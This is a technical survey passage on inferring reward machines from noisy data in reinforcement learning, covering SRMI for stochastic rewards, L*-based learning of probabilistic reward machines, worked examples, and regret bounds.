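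State merging can infer reward machines as well as ordinary automata, even though a reward machine outputs a reward at every step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole trace. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) adapts RPNI to reward machines, and its method runs up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. The paper's environments are deterministic, so a noisy version would need a statistical test in place of the exact check for whether two states can be merged. The method also learns a second machine that predicts the agent's next observation. In the paper's example, the agent needs a key to enter a room, but the smallest machine that predicts the rewards doesn't record whether the agent has the key.

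MaxSAT's soft constraints can also be used here, but their weights must be chosen carefully because successful episodes are often rare. In the earlier example of trips to the office, false coffee detections made the correct rule misclassify about 350 of 900 failures. With equal weights, rejecting every trace has a lower error because it misclassifies only the 100 successes. For their decision trees, Gaglione and colleagues give the successes half of the total weight and the failures the other half. Rejecting every trace then has a weighted error of 50%, while the correct rule has one of $0.5 \times 350/900 \approx 19\%$, so the learner would choose the correct rule.

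Contradictory traces are another problem because they can keep the search from ending. The method of Gaglione and colleagues always terminates because they assume that no trace has both verdicts, so some formula fits the whole sample. False coffee detections violate this assumption. With equal weights and a 5% tolerance, no formula in the coffee example would be accurate enough, and the search would never end.

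The guarantees for random samples are also less useful when an agent collects its own data. An agent that always fetches coffee before going to the office can't find out whether the coffee was necessary. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves that data from a fixed policy may never distinguish two candidate models, even if the agent visits every state and no matter how much data it collects. The paper's algorithm compares two given models and returns an action that would distinguish them. In three of the four test environments, data from the original policy could not distinguish the candidates, but adding the suggested action made this possible in all three.

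Queries could help an agent choose such experiments. The agent could often repeat them to average out wrong verdicts, which Ye and colleagues could not do in their experiments.

Methods for learning from noisy examples are hardest to transfer to reward machines when the noise is in the events. A false detection puts a trace on the wrong branch of the prefix tree, where its correct verdict distorts the branch's verdict frequencies. In the coffee example, the branch {coffee}, {office} has a success rate of about 22%, although real deliveries always succeed. DeepDFA's probabilistic input is the closest fit for learning reward machines because it keeps the uncertainty about each letter. However, DeepDFA takes one letter per step, while an event label can contain any combination of propositions, so each combination must be a separate letter with its own transition table. Eight propositions give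 256 letters and as many tables.

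## Learning a machine whose rewards are random

Random rewards change only the reward values along a trace's path through the machine, while a wrong event label puts the trace on the wrong path. With random rewards, a learner can therefore look for the same deterministic structure as with clean data and estimate the reward values separately. Corazza and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2022, and their 2025 version adds the full proofs.

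### Stochastic reward machines

In the Mining task, an agent moves around a grid and sometimes slips. It must pick up equipment (E), find gold (G) or platinum (P), and take the ore to a marketplace (M). Stepping into a trap (T) ends the episode without a reward. Ore purity and market prices vary, so a platinum sale earns between 0.8 and 1.2 and a gold sale between 0.9 and 1.3, with all values in each range equally likely. The means are 1 for platinum and 1.1 for gold. (The paper's text swaps the two means, but its diagram and its worked trace agree on these values.)

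A stochastic reward machine differs from an ordinary one only in its output. When it reads the label $\ell$ in state $v$, it draws the reward from a probability distribution $\sigma(v, \ell)$. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every distribution has a single possible value.

The machine for Mining has five states. Equipment leads from the initial state $v_I$ to $v_1$. From there, platinum leads to $v_2$ and gold to $v_3$. Reaching the market from $v_2$ or $v_3$ ends the task in $v_T$, with a reward from the platinum range or the gold range, respectively. A trap leads from any state to $v_T$ with a reward of 0, and every other label leaves the state unchanged and earns 0. For the labels {}, {E}, {}, {P}, {}, {}, {M}, the machine outputs six zeros and then a random reward from the platinum range.

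Each reward is a separate draw. If a single random event affects several later rewards, as when a pot of coffee turns out weak, modeling it requires the random transitions of Dohmen and colleagues instead.

### Why the means are enough

Two stochastic reward machines $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are equivalent in expectation if, for every label sequence $\lambda$ and every step $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{A}(\lambda)_i] = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{B}(\lambda)_i].$$

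Corazza and colleagues prove that two such machines have the same optimal policy in the same environment. They replace every distribution with its mean. This doesn't change the expected return of any policy, because the expected value of a discounted sum depends only on the expected value of each term. Both machines then become ordinary reward machines that output the same numbers, so they rank all policies the same way.

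A learner therefore needs only the mean of each reward, not its full distribution, provided the agent maximises its expected return. A machine that outputs exactly 1 for every platinum sale would then do as well as the true one. If the agent instead had to earn at least 0.85 on every sale, the distributions would matter, because one platinum sale in eight earns less than that and no gold sale does.

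QRM also works with a stochastic reward machine. When it updates the estimates for machine states the agent is not in, it draws a reward from the machine's output distribution. Q-learning averages these draws over time.

### How SRMI finds the machine

The learning algorithm, Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI), has to know in advance how far a reward can be from its mean. This bound, $\epsilon_c$, is half the width of the widest reward range, which is 0.2 in Mining. A trace with rewards $r_1 \dots r_k$ is $\epsilon_c$-consistent with a machine that outputs the distributions $d_1 \dots d_k$ if

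$$|r_i - \mathbb{E}[d_i]| \le \epsilon_c \quad \text{for every step } i.$$

SRMI stores every trace in a set $A$. When a trace is inconsistent with the current machine, SRMI also adds it to a smaller set $X$ of counterexamples and checks whether it can keep the machine's structure and only shift the means. This is possible if, for every transition, the highest and lowest rewards in $X$ for that transition differ by at most $2\epsilon_c$. The trace is then a Type 1 counterexample. Otherwise, it is a Type 2 counterexample, and SRMI searches for a new structure.

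Like JIRP, SRMI tries machines of increasing size. Its solver, Z3, can handle inequalities between real numbers as well as true-or-false variables. In the formula, $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true if label $\ell$ leads from state $p$ to state $q$, $x_{\lambda,v}$ is true if the machine is in state $v$ after the label sequence $\lambda$, and the real number $o_{v,\ell}$ is the mean reward for label $\ell$ in state $v$. There are four constraints:

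1. Before reading any label, the machine is in $v_I$ and in no other state.
2. For each state and label, exactly one of the variables $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true, so the machine is deterministic.
3. The runs follow the transitions. For every recorded sequence $\lambda\ell$ and all states $p$ and $q$, $(x_{\lambda,p} \wedge d_{p,\ell,q}) \Rightarrow x_{\lambda\ell,q}$.
4. The rewards fit within the bound. If $r$ is the reward recorded for label $\ell$ after $\lambda$, then $x_{\lambda,v} \Rightarrow |o_{v,\ell} - r| \le \epsilon_c$ for every state $v$.

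With $\epsilon_c = 0$, the fourth constraint would require an exact match, as JIRP does.

The solver may return any means that satisfy these constraints, and they can be far from the true ones. Corazza and colleagues give the example of a one-state machine whose reward lies between 0 and 1 for one label and between 10 and 100 for another. The bound is 45, so the solver can return any value from −44 to 45 as the first label's mean.

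SRMI therefore re-estimates the means after every counterexample. It runs all the consistent traces in $A$ through the new machine and sets each transition's mean to the midpoint between its highest and lowest rewards. The midpoint is always within $\epsilon_c$ of every one of those rewards, but the average may not be. If four platinum sales earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2, the average is 0.9, which is 0.3 away from the last sale. For uniform noise, the midpoint is also more accurate, with a standard error of about 0.013 after 20 platinum sales, compared with 0.026 for the average.

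The midpoint is a poor estimate of the mean reward if the noise is skewed. If platinum usually sold for close to 0.8 and only rarely for close to 1.2, the mean might be 0.85, but the midpoint would approach 1. The paper's version for skewed noise keeps two copies of the machine, one that uses midpoints to detect counterexamples and another that uses averages to train the agent.

SRMI gives every output of the learned machine a range of the same width, $2\epsilon_c$, so the ranges don't show how much each reward varies. In Mining, for example, even the steps that always earn 0 have an output range of −0.2 to 0.2. To find a reward's actual spread, one has to look at the collected samples.

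### Four episodes worked by hand

Suppose SRMI starts with a one-state machine that always outputs 0, and the bound is 0.2. For simplicity, we leave out the steps without events. Every step before the market earns 0.

| Episode | Events | Reward at the market | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, P, M | 0.95 | 1 | The mean for M becomes 0.95 |
| 2 | E, G, M | 1.25 | 1 | The mean for M becomes 1.10 |
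| 3 | P, M | 0 | 2 | SRMI finds a two-state machine |
| 4 | E, P, M | 0.82 | 2 | SRMI finds a three-state machine |

The first reward is too far from 0, but any mean between 0.75 and 1.15 fits it. The second requires a mean between 1.05 and 1.45. The two ranges overlap from 1.05 to 1.15, so one state is still enough. The midpoint of the two rewards is 1.10.

In the third episode, the agent has no equipment and earns nothing, so the mean for the same label must be between −0.2 and 0.2. This rules out a one-state machine. In every two-state machine that fits, {E} changes the state, and the two equipped trips reach the market in the same state. The mean in that state stays at 1.10.

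The fourth reward requires a mean between 0.62 and 1.02, while the gold sale still requires at least 1.05. Platinum and gold must therefore lead to different states. In one solution, the machine stays in the equipped state after finding platinum and moves to a third state after finding gold. The estimated means are 0.885 for platinum and 1.25 for gold. Their gap is much larger than the true 0.1, but later sales will correct it. This machine also wrongly predicts a reward of 0.885 for an agent that brings equipment but no ore. The first such trip will be another Type 2 counterexample, and SRMI will have to search for a new structure.

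In this example, SRMI separates the two ores early because the prices happen to be far apart. It can separate them only if the data include a gold sale that earns at least 0.4 more than a platinum sale, which happens in only one in 32 random pairs. The chance that such a pair has appeared is about 76% after ten sales of each ore and about 97% after 20. An agent that has not yet separated the ores loses little, since they differ by only 0.1 on average.

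### When noise hides a difference

Some differences stay hidden however many traces the agent collects. To exclude them, Corazza and colleagues make an assumption about the rewards, which they call Assumption 1. If the ranges of two outputs both fit inside a single interval of width $2\epsilon_c$, the outputs must have the same mean. For outputs $D_1$ and $D_2$ whose rewards run from $a_1$ to $b_1$ and from $a_2$ to $b_2$, the condition is

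$$\max(b_1, b_2) - \min(a_1, a_2) \le 2\epsilon_c \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[D_1] = \mathbb{E}[D_2].$$

Mining satisfies the assumption. The platinum and gold ranges together stretch from 0.8 to 1.3, a width of 0.5, and the limit is 0.4. The paper also tests two pairs of uniform distributions, both with a bound of 0.5:

| Ranges | Means | Fit in one interval of width 1? | Assumption 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
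| [0.1, 0.2] and [0, 1] | 0.15 and 0.5 | Yes | Violated |
| [0.1, 0.9] and [0, 1] | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | Satisfied |

For the first pair, suppose the market buys silver for 0.1 to 0.2 and gems for 0 to 1. No two sales differ by more than 1, so the smallest consistent machine can use the same state for both goods, with a mean near 0.5. An agent trained with this machine would overvalue silver and might always sell it if the silver mine were closer. The difference between the goods would be obvious from a few sales, because 90% of gem sales fall outside the silver range. SRMI does not detect it because the consistency check uses only how far apart the rewards are, not how often each value occurs.

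A single very noisy reward can hide the rest of the task, because the same bound applies to every output. If Mining had a third ore that sold for anything between 0 and 10, the bound would be 5. Every reward at the market would be within 5 of a mean of 5, including the reward of 0 for arriving without equipment, so a one-state machine would fit all the traces. Corazza and colleagues are convinced that the assumption holds in a large class of practical problems, but a task that mixes steady and volatile rewards can easily violate it. A separate bound for each label wouldn't help here, since all the sales share the label {M}.

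In another respect, the assumption is stricter than necessary. The machine stores a separate mean for each label, so two outputs can be confused only if they occur on the same label in different states.

### Why SRMI converges

The main theorem states that SRMI converges in the limit to a machine equivalent in expectation to the true one if Assumption 1 holds and the agent keeps trying random actions with some fixed probability. The agent's policy then converges to an optimal one. The proof follows the one for JIRP and requires the same impractically long episodes.

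The first part shows that the structure eventually stops changing. The argument is the same as for JIRP, except that each Type 2 counterexample permanently rules out a structure with any choice of mean rewards, instead of a single machine. The true structure always fits, because every reward is within $\epsilon_c$ of its true mean.

The second part shows that each transition in the final structure collects rewards with a single mean, which the midpoint approaches as samples accumulate. If a transition combined rewards from two distributions with different means, their combined range would be wider than $2\epsilon_c$ by Assumption 1, so the agent would eventually observe two rewards too far apart to share a mean. That would be a Type 2 counterexample, and the structure would not be final.

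SRMI estimates the means only after a counterexample, so the proof also depends on Type 1 counterexamples continuing to occur. They do for the noisiest rewards, but less and less often. If SRMI has just estimated the mean price of platinum from 1,000 sales, the chance that the next sale is a counterexample is about 1 in 2,000. This rarity helps because SRMI also resets everything the agent has learned about its policy after each counterexample, even if the mean has barely changed.

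The theorem gives no limit on how many episodes this takes.

### The experiments on Mining and Harvest

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a baseline that tries to average out the noise. When the baseline finds a counterexample, it pauses training and replays the same trajectory until it has enough samples. It then averages the rewards at each step, merges averages that seem to estimate the same mean, and passes the cleaned traces to JIRP's exact learner. The number of samples it needs depends on the noise bound and on the smallest difference between two means, which the user must also know.

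On Mining, the baseline used 20 samples per counterexample. The average of 20 platinum sales has a standard error of 0.026, so about 5% of the time it is off by more than 0.05, which is half the gap between the ores' mean rewards. This is reasonably accurate, but the agent has to run 20 episodes to get what the exact learner treats as one trace.

Each algorithm ran ten times, for up to 3 million steps on Mining. SRMI reached the optimal policy faster than the baseline. JIRP timed out while searching for ever larger machines. When the researchers replaced the random prices with fixed ones, all three algorithms did equally well. They conclude that SRMI takes no extra runtime on clean data, but the published curves measure training in steps, so they don't show how long the solver took.

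In the second task, Harvest, the agent must follow a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, in that order. The penalty for breaking the cycle is between 0.8 and 1.2. The field is in good, medium or bad condition, and the value of the crop depends on the condition at harvest. The condition changes randomly at each step, with one of the three having probability 0.8 of coming next and the other two 0.1 each. The event label is the complete transition (the old condition, the action and the new condition), so there are 36 possible labels. The true machine has six states.

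These labels make replaying nearly impossible, because the agent can repeat its actions but not the changes in the field. The chance of reproducing a particular four-step cycle is at most $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. For a 20-step trajectory with four of the less likely changes, it is $0.8^{16} \times 0.1^4$, or about 1 in 355,000. The whole Harvest experiment lasted 25,000 steps. The baseline got stuck trying to collect just five samples, and JIRP timed out again. SRMI learned the optimal policy, since it can use each trace without having to replay it. Without reward noise, the three algorithms again did equally well.

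SRMI also clearly outperformed two deep reinforcement learning methods on both tasks. One was a Q-learning network that received the last 200 labels as input. The other was a hierarchical method that had an advantage over SRMI because it was given the structure of the true machine.

These results support the central claim that a learner can handle bounded reward noise without repeating trajectories. The experiments cover only two small tasks, both with uniform noise, and don't test what happens when the noise bound is wrong.

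### What happens when the bound is wrong

In Mining, a bound of 0.25 or more lets the platinum and gold prices fit inside one interval, so SRMI can merge the two ores permanently. A bound between 0.2 and 0.25 still separates them but can leave an inaccurate estimate uncorrected. With a bound of 0.24, an estimate of 0.97 for platinum is within the bound of every possible price, so no sale will contradict it. Once counterexamples stop, SRMI no longer updates its estimates. The convergence proof avoids this by defining the bound as exactly half the width of the widest range. In practice, SRMI could estimate the means regularly instead of waiting for a counterexample.

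A bound that is too tight causes worse problems. With a bound of 0.15, two gold sales are incompatible if their prices differ by more than 0.3, which is true of one pair in 16. If both sales have the same label sequence, no machine of any size can fit them, and the search for a larger machine never ends. If the label sequences differ, for example because one trip took an extra step, the learner may add unnecessary states to separate the two trips.

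The same happens with noise that has no upper limit. Suppose platinum prices followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the user set the bound at 0.2. After about 27 sales, the gap between the highest and lowest price would average 0.4, the most that SRMI allows. A larger bound would delay the contradiction but hide the difference between the ores.

A single outlier can cause this failure. If a faulty record shows a price of 5 for one platinum sale, SRMI can't discard it, because the solver must satisfy the fourth constraint for every reward in $X$. Making that constraint soft, as MaxSAT learners do with verdicts, might help, because the solver could then accept a penalty and ignore the outlier. Corazza and colleagues don't test this change.

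SRMI also depends on correct event labels. If the detector misses the equipment on a successful trip, the trace has the same labels as a trip without equipment, which earns 0. With a noise bound large enough to cover both rewards, SRMI would learn a machine that doesn't require the equipment. In their 2026 overview of related work, Parac and colleagues list separate methods for random transitions, random rewards and noisy labels, but none that combines them.

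### Learning without a known bound

Research on regular decision processes offers a way to avoid the noise bound. In a regular decision process, a hidden deterministic automaton reads the agent's actions and observations, and its state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. This is more general than a stochastic reward machine because the environment's behaviour, as well as the rewards, can depend on the history. But the rewards must come from a finite set, so a user would have to round continuous prices, for example to the nearest tenth.

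*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) shows how to learn such models from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Learners of this kind compare the probabilities of what follows different histories, much as ALERGIA does. They could therefore separate silver from gems in the earlier example, where SRMI fails. They also have guarantees on how many episodes are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy with high probability.

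These guarantees replace Assumption 1 with a statistical condition that *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) calls distinguishability. When the agent acts at random, either every continuation must be equally likely after any two histories, or the probability of some continuation must differ between them by more than $\mu$. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more data the learner needs. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence if parity with noise is hard to learn.

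The value of $\mu$ can be tiny even in simple tasks. Deb and colleagues use a maze in which a signal at the start of a corridor shows whether to turn up or down at the far end. The signal affects the reward only after the agent has walked the whole corridor. If the corridor takes ten moves and the agent chooses among four directions at random, it follows any particular sequence of ten moves about once in a million attempts. Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of patterns, such as a certain reward appearing at any point in the episode. A pattern combines many continuations, so its probability can be much larger. For tasks that simple patterns can describe, their method needs exponentially less data.

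A result by Murjani and Patel helps to estimate the disadvantage of giving up the noise bound. They compare two given models whose probabilities are estimated from data. Their test measures the difference between two distributions as the largest gap between their probabilities for the same outcome. Two estimates of the same probability almost always differ slightly, so the test ignores differences below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, it gives the right answer if every estimate is accurate to within a quarter of the smallest real difference.

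In Mining, with prices grouped into intervals of 0.1, the largest gap between the ores is 25 percentage points, because a quarter of platinum sales earn less than 0.9 and no gold sales do. The estimates must therefore be accurate to within 6.25 points. Estimating a probability of 25% this accurately, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 sales of each ore. With a correct noise bound, 20 sales of each would probably be enough to tell the ores apart.

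## Learning a machine whose transitions are random

Dohmen and colleagues use random transitions, instead of random outputs, to represent random events that affect several later rewards. This makes learning harder because the same event labels can lead to different machine states.

### Probabilistic reward machines

A probabilistic reward machine has a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$ and a finite set $\Gamma$ of reward values. When it reads the label $\ell$ in state $u$, it moves to state $u'$ with probability $\tau(u, \ell, u')$ and outputs the reward $\sigma(u, \ell, u')$ from $\Gamma$. Each transition has a fixed reward, so only the choice of the next state is random.

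The handwritten machine for the task with weak coffee has five states: no coffee, good coffee, weak coffee and two end states that the machine never leaves. Collecting coffee leads to the good-coffee state with probability 0.9 and to the weak-coffee state with probability 0.1, and earns 0 either way. Reaching the office then earns 1 from the good-coffee state and 0 from the weak-coffee state.

To calculate the probability of a reward sequence, let $M(\ell, r)$ be the matrix that contains $\tau(u, \ell, u')$ for every transition with reward $r$ and 0 for every other transition. Then

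$$P(r_1 \dots r_n \mid \ell_1 \dots \ell_n) = \mathbf{e}_{u_0}\, M(\ell_1, r_1) \cdots M(\ell_n, r_n)\, \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{u_0}$ is a row vector with a 1 for the initial state and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For coffee followed by the office, with rewards 0 and 1, the first matrix puts a weight of 0.9 on good coffee and 0.1 on weak coffee. The second keeps only the good coffee, so the probability is 0.9.

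If the robot delivers two cups from the same pot, the first reward reveals the quality of the second cup, which can change what the robot should do. Suppose it can refill the pot between deliveries without losing reward. A stochastic reward machine gives each cup an expected reward of 0.9 whatever happened before, so the robot has no reason to refill. With a probabilistic reward machine, the robot can learn to refill only after a cup that earns no reward, which raises the expected total from 1.8 to $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.89$.

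### Reward-determinism

A probabilistic reward machine is reward-deterministic if the current state, the label and the reward determine the next state. An agent can then follow the machine exactly by watching the labels and rewards. The five-state coffee machine doesn't have this property, because collecting coffee earns 0 whether the cup is good or weak. The equivalent four-state machine that the algorithm learned does have it, because the random draw happens at the office, where the rewards 1 and 0 lead to different end states. Nothing earns a reward in either end state, but the machine needs both because each transition can have only one reward.

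The algorithm always returns a reward-deterministic machine, but some tasks have no finite machine of this kind. Suppose that the coffee goes cold with probability 0.1 at every step and only warm coffee earns a reward. A probabilistic reward machine needs a few states, including one for warm coffee and one for cold. But the agent receives only zero rewards on the way to the office, and the chance of a reward after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, so a reward-deterministic machine would need a separate state for every value of $k$.

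The table compares what each kind of machine can represent exactly.

| Reward process | Stochastic reward machine | Probabilistic reward machine | Reward-deterministic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup, weak 10% of the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two cups from the same pot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coffee that may go cold at every step | No | Yes | No |
| Ore prices anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 | Yes | No, only rounded prices | No, only rounded prices |

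Any stochastic reward machine with finitely many reward values has a reward-deterministic equivalent, which contains a copy of each state for every reward that can lead to it.

The paper's formal definition of the learning problem is narrower than this table suggests. It gives the environment a reward distribution for each label sequence, and it requires the machine's probability for a reward sequence to equal the product of the probabilities at each step. This makes the rewards independent once the labels are known, which rules out the example of two cups from one pot. Under this definition, past rewards don't help predict later ones, so a stochastic reward machine, whose state depends only on the labels, can represent everything that a reward-deterministic machine can. The algorithm records past rewards as well as labels, so it can also collect the data needed to detect correlated rewards.

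### The table of reward frequencies

The algorithm adapts a version of L\* from *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019). That version learns a model of a random system by choosing the system's inputs and counting its outputs. Here, the inputs are event labels and the outputs are rewards.

The learner keeps a table. Each row is a sequence of labels and rewards that may lead to a new state, and each column is a continuation that ends in a label. Each cell records how often each reward followed the row's sequence and the column's continuation. The example below leaves out steps without events and writes "coffee/0" for a coffee label with a reward of 0. Its cells show invented counts of the samples that ended with a reward of 1.

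| Sequence so far | Coffee | Office | Coffee/0, then office |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 1,820 of 2,000 |
| Coffee/0 | 0 of 600 | 1,820 of 2,000 | 364 of 400 |
| Coffee/0, office/1 | 0 of 600 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 300 |
| Coffee/0, office/0 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 20 |

The learner compares two rows column by column with the Hoeffding test that ALERGIA uses. The rows are compatible if no column shows a significant difference. Dohmen and colleagues suggest a significance level of $1/M^3$ after $M$ samples. With 10,000 samples, the level is $10^{-12}$, and two frequencies based on $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds $3.76(1/\sqrt{n_1} + 1/\sqrt{n_2})$. In the office column, the first two rows have frequencies of 0 and 0.91. This gap exceeds the threshold of 0.15, so the rows represent different states.

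(The paper's definition of a significant difference contains a slip. It calls two cells different if both contain data or if their frequencies differ by more than the threshold. Any two cells with data would then be different. Tappler and colleagues require both conditions.)

The learner can build a machine once the table is closed and consistent:

- The table is closed if every observed one-step extension of a stored sequence is compatible with a row that already represents a state. If an extension isn't, the learner adds it as a new row. This is how "coffee/0" becomes a state.
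- The table is consistent if compatible rows remain compatible after the same label and reward. In the example, the first and third rows agree on every single label. But after another coffee, the office earns a reward 91% of the time from the first row and never from the third. The learner therefore adds the column "coffee/0, then office", which separates the start of the task from its end.

Compatibility is not transitive. If the threshold is 0.15, a frequency of 0.9 is compatible with both 0.8 and 1.0, but those two are not compatible with each other. The learner therefore assigns each row to a representative, the compatible row with the most data about the next step.

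With little data, the learner can choose the wrong one. The last row in the example is an unrewarded delivery, after which the task is over. It has only 20 samples in the last column, where its threshold against the first row is 0.93, slightly more than the observed difference of 0.91, so it is compatible with both the start and the end of the task. The learner chooses the start because it has more data, and concludes that the robot can try again after delivering weak coffee. With 25 samples, the threshold would fall to 0.84 and rule out the start, but only one delivery in ten is unrewarded, so these samples accumulate slowly.

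A less strict significance level would also have avoided this mistake. Tappler and colleagues' convergence proof requires a level that falls as data accumulates, but a fixed level of 0.05 worked better in their experiments. At that level, the threshold with 20 samples would be 0.33.

To build the hypothesis, the learner makes a state from each representative and the last reward. It estimates the transition probabilities by dividing the counts. If a label has too few samples in some state, the learner sends that transition to a sink state to mark it as unknown.

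### How the agent answers queries

L\* uses membership queries, about what follows a given sequence, and equivalence queries, about whether the hypothesis is correct. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to answer both kinds by acting.

For a membership query, the learner builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the requested sequence. If the query is coffee followed by the office, for example, the temporary machine gives 1 at the coffee machine and then 1 at the office. The learner uses Q-learning to train the agent to produce the whole sequence and records the real task's rewards in the table.

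The agent can produce the labels in a query but can't control the task's random rewards, so it needs about ten deliveries to get one sample of what follows weak coffee. The temporary machine also ignores other labels between the requested ones, so the agent may earn that machine's full reward with a trace that has the right labels in order but extra labels between them. The count for that trace then goes into a different cell.

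For an equivalence query, the agent explores with the current hypothesis while learning a policy for the real rewards. It looks for a counterexample, which is a trace that is impossible under the hypothesis or leads to its sink state. The learner adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table. If the agent finds no counterexample in a set number of episodes, the algorithm stops.

This check can miss a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the table had no row for a completed delivery, and every delivery in the hypothesis led back to the start. A second delivery would then have a 91% chance of earning a reward under the hypothesis, although second deliveries never earn one. An unrewarded second delivery would still have a 9% probability, so no single trace would be impossible. Tappler and colleagues also compare the frequencies in all recorded traces with the hypothesis, which would reveal the error.

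The pseudocode has another weakness when rewards are correlated. It runs the hypothesis alongside the real task but draws the hypothesis's next state at random, without using the observed reward. In the example with two cups from one pot, the hypothesis might move to its weak-pot state after a cup that earned a reward. The real pot would be good 90% of the time whichever state the hypothesis was in, so the agent couldn't learn when to refill. Choosing the next state that matches the observed reward fixes this, and there is only one such state because the hypothesis is reward-deterministic. The random draw does no harm if rewards are independent given the labels, as the formal definition requires.

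### What the convergence proof covers

Dohmen and colleagues state that, if every label sequence can occur, the hypotheses almost surely converge to the true machine or an equivalent one. If some sequences cannot occur, the learned machine still becomes equivalent to the true one on all sequences that can, so the agent can find an optimal policy. The argument relies on the convergence proof of Tappler and colleagues, which assumes uniformly random inputs. To imitate such inputs, the agent starts each query with a very low learning rate, so it explores almost at random for a long initial period.

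The theorem requires episodes of at least $k^2+1$ steps, where $k$ is the number of states in the true machine. Two machines with $k$ states each have $k^2$ pairs of states, so a distinguishing sequence longer than $k^2$ steps visits some pair twice, and one can cut out the loop between the two visits. For the four-state coffee machine, the formula gives 17 steps, far fewer than in the proof for JIRP.

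However, 17 steps are enough only if the agent can produce any label at any time. If the coffee machine is 20 steps away, the agent can't reach it within 17 steps. Applying the same argument to all 432 combinations of grid cell and machine state gives a bound of 186,625 steps.

The theorem also requires the task to have a finite reward-deterministic machine, a condition its statement omits. The task in which the coffee goes cold has no such machine. The learner could only approximate one, adding states for longer trips as it collected enough data to distinguish their success rates.

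### Moving the random draws into the environment

An ordinary reward machine can handle these tasks if the environment makes the random draws. Dohmen and colleagues start with an environment of $m$ states and a reward-deterministic machine of $n$ states. They build a new environment with $mn$ states, which records the result of each draw, and a deterministic reward machine that tracks which of the $n$ original states are still possible. The deterministic machine may need on the order of $2^n$ states, one for each subset of the original $n$. For the coffee task, with 108 grid cells and 4 machine states, this gives 432 environment states and about 16 machine states. For a 20-state machine, the deterministic version could need about a million states.

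The paper's introduction says that this exponential growth is necessary, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. The construction also keeps the original event labels, which cannot work for the coffee task. Coffee followed by the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, and a deterministic machine cannot output both for the same labels. To fix this, the new environment would also have to report the result of each random draw. A deterministic machine with the original $n$ states would then be enough, because each report would determine its next state. The stronger reason to use a probabilistic reward machine is that the agent often has no detector for the result.

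### Experiments and sample counts

Dohmen and colleagues tested their algorithm on the coffee task and other small problems, and it consistently learned each machine in less than a minute on a laptop. The running time grew exponentially with the number of machine states and linearly with the number of transitions. The algorithm worked best when the agent could produce every label from anywhere, for example when the labels described its actions. It performed poorly when some labels became very rare, because it could not distinguish impossible sequences from ones that hadn't occurred yet. The paper doesn't report how many samples the algorithm used.

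Tappler and colleagues ran experiments that give an idea of how much data such a learner needs, although they learned models of whole systems instead of reward machines. Their learner could also choose any input at any time, while a robot has to walk to the coffee machine to produce a coffee label. They compared their learner with IOALERGIA, which received about the same amount of randomly collected data.

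| System | True states | Traces | States found | States found by IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid world | 35 | 391,530 | 35 | 21 |
| Second grid world | 72 | 515,950 | 72 | 31 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 98,064 | 163 | 94 |

In the first grid world, the best strategy reaches the goal within 11 steps with a probability of 0.962. The L\* model gave 0.965 and the IOALERGIA model 0.231. The consensus protocol needed fewer traces because it has many outputs, which make its states easier to tell apart. A task with only two reward values, such as 0 and 1, lacks this advantage. The learned model can also be wrong about states that the learner rarely reaches. In the protocol, the two processes can finish with different results with a probability of up to 10.7%, but the learned model gave this outcome a probability of zero.

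### What is known when the machine is given

If the agent doesn't have to learn the machine, theorists can say much more about how quickly it learns to act. They measure this by regret, the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with an optimal policy.

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the agent knows the machine completely and can see its current state. Their example is a warehouse robot that fetches and delivers items. The item isn't ready 20% of the time, and the delivery location is busy 10% of the time. With episodes of $H$ steps, $O$ environment states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, the main term of the regret grows, up to constants and logarithms, as

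$$\sqrt{HOAT}.$$

The number of machine states $Q$ appears only inside a logarithm. An algorithm that treats every pair of environment state and machine state as unrelated can't guarantee better than $\sqrt{HQOAT}$, which is twice as much for a machine with four states. The improvement is possible because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves, so whatever the robot learns about moving through the warehouse while looking for an item also applies when it is carrying one. Their algorithm uses the known machine to calculate how errors in the estimated movements affect future rewards, and explores more where these errors matter.

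This term dominates only after at least $H^3O^3A^2$ steps. For the 4×4 warehouse in the experiments, with five actions and episodes of 12 steps, that is about 177 million steps. In experiments on grids of 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 cells, the algorithm had less regret than the standard one much sooner than that, and the gap grew with the size of the grid and the length of the episodes.

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, let the agent see the machine's state but not its transition probabilities. In their example, a robot does laundry. With an access card, it has a 95% chance of starting the washing machine, and with neither card nor laundry, only 1%. Their model also allows each reward to be random. The task continues forever, and one of their two algorithms has a regret that grows as

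$$D\sqrt{(Q^2E + O^2A)T}.$$

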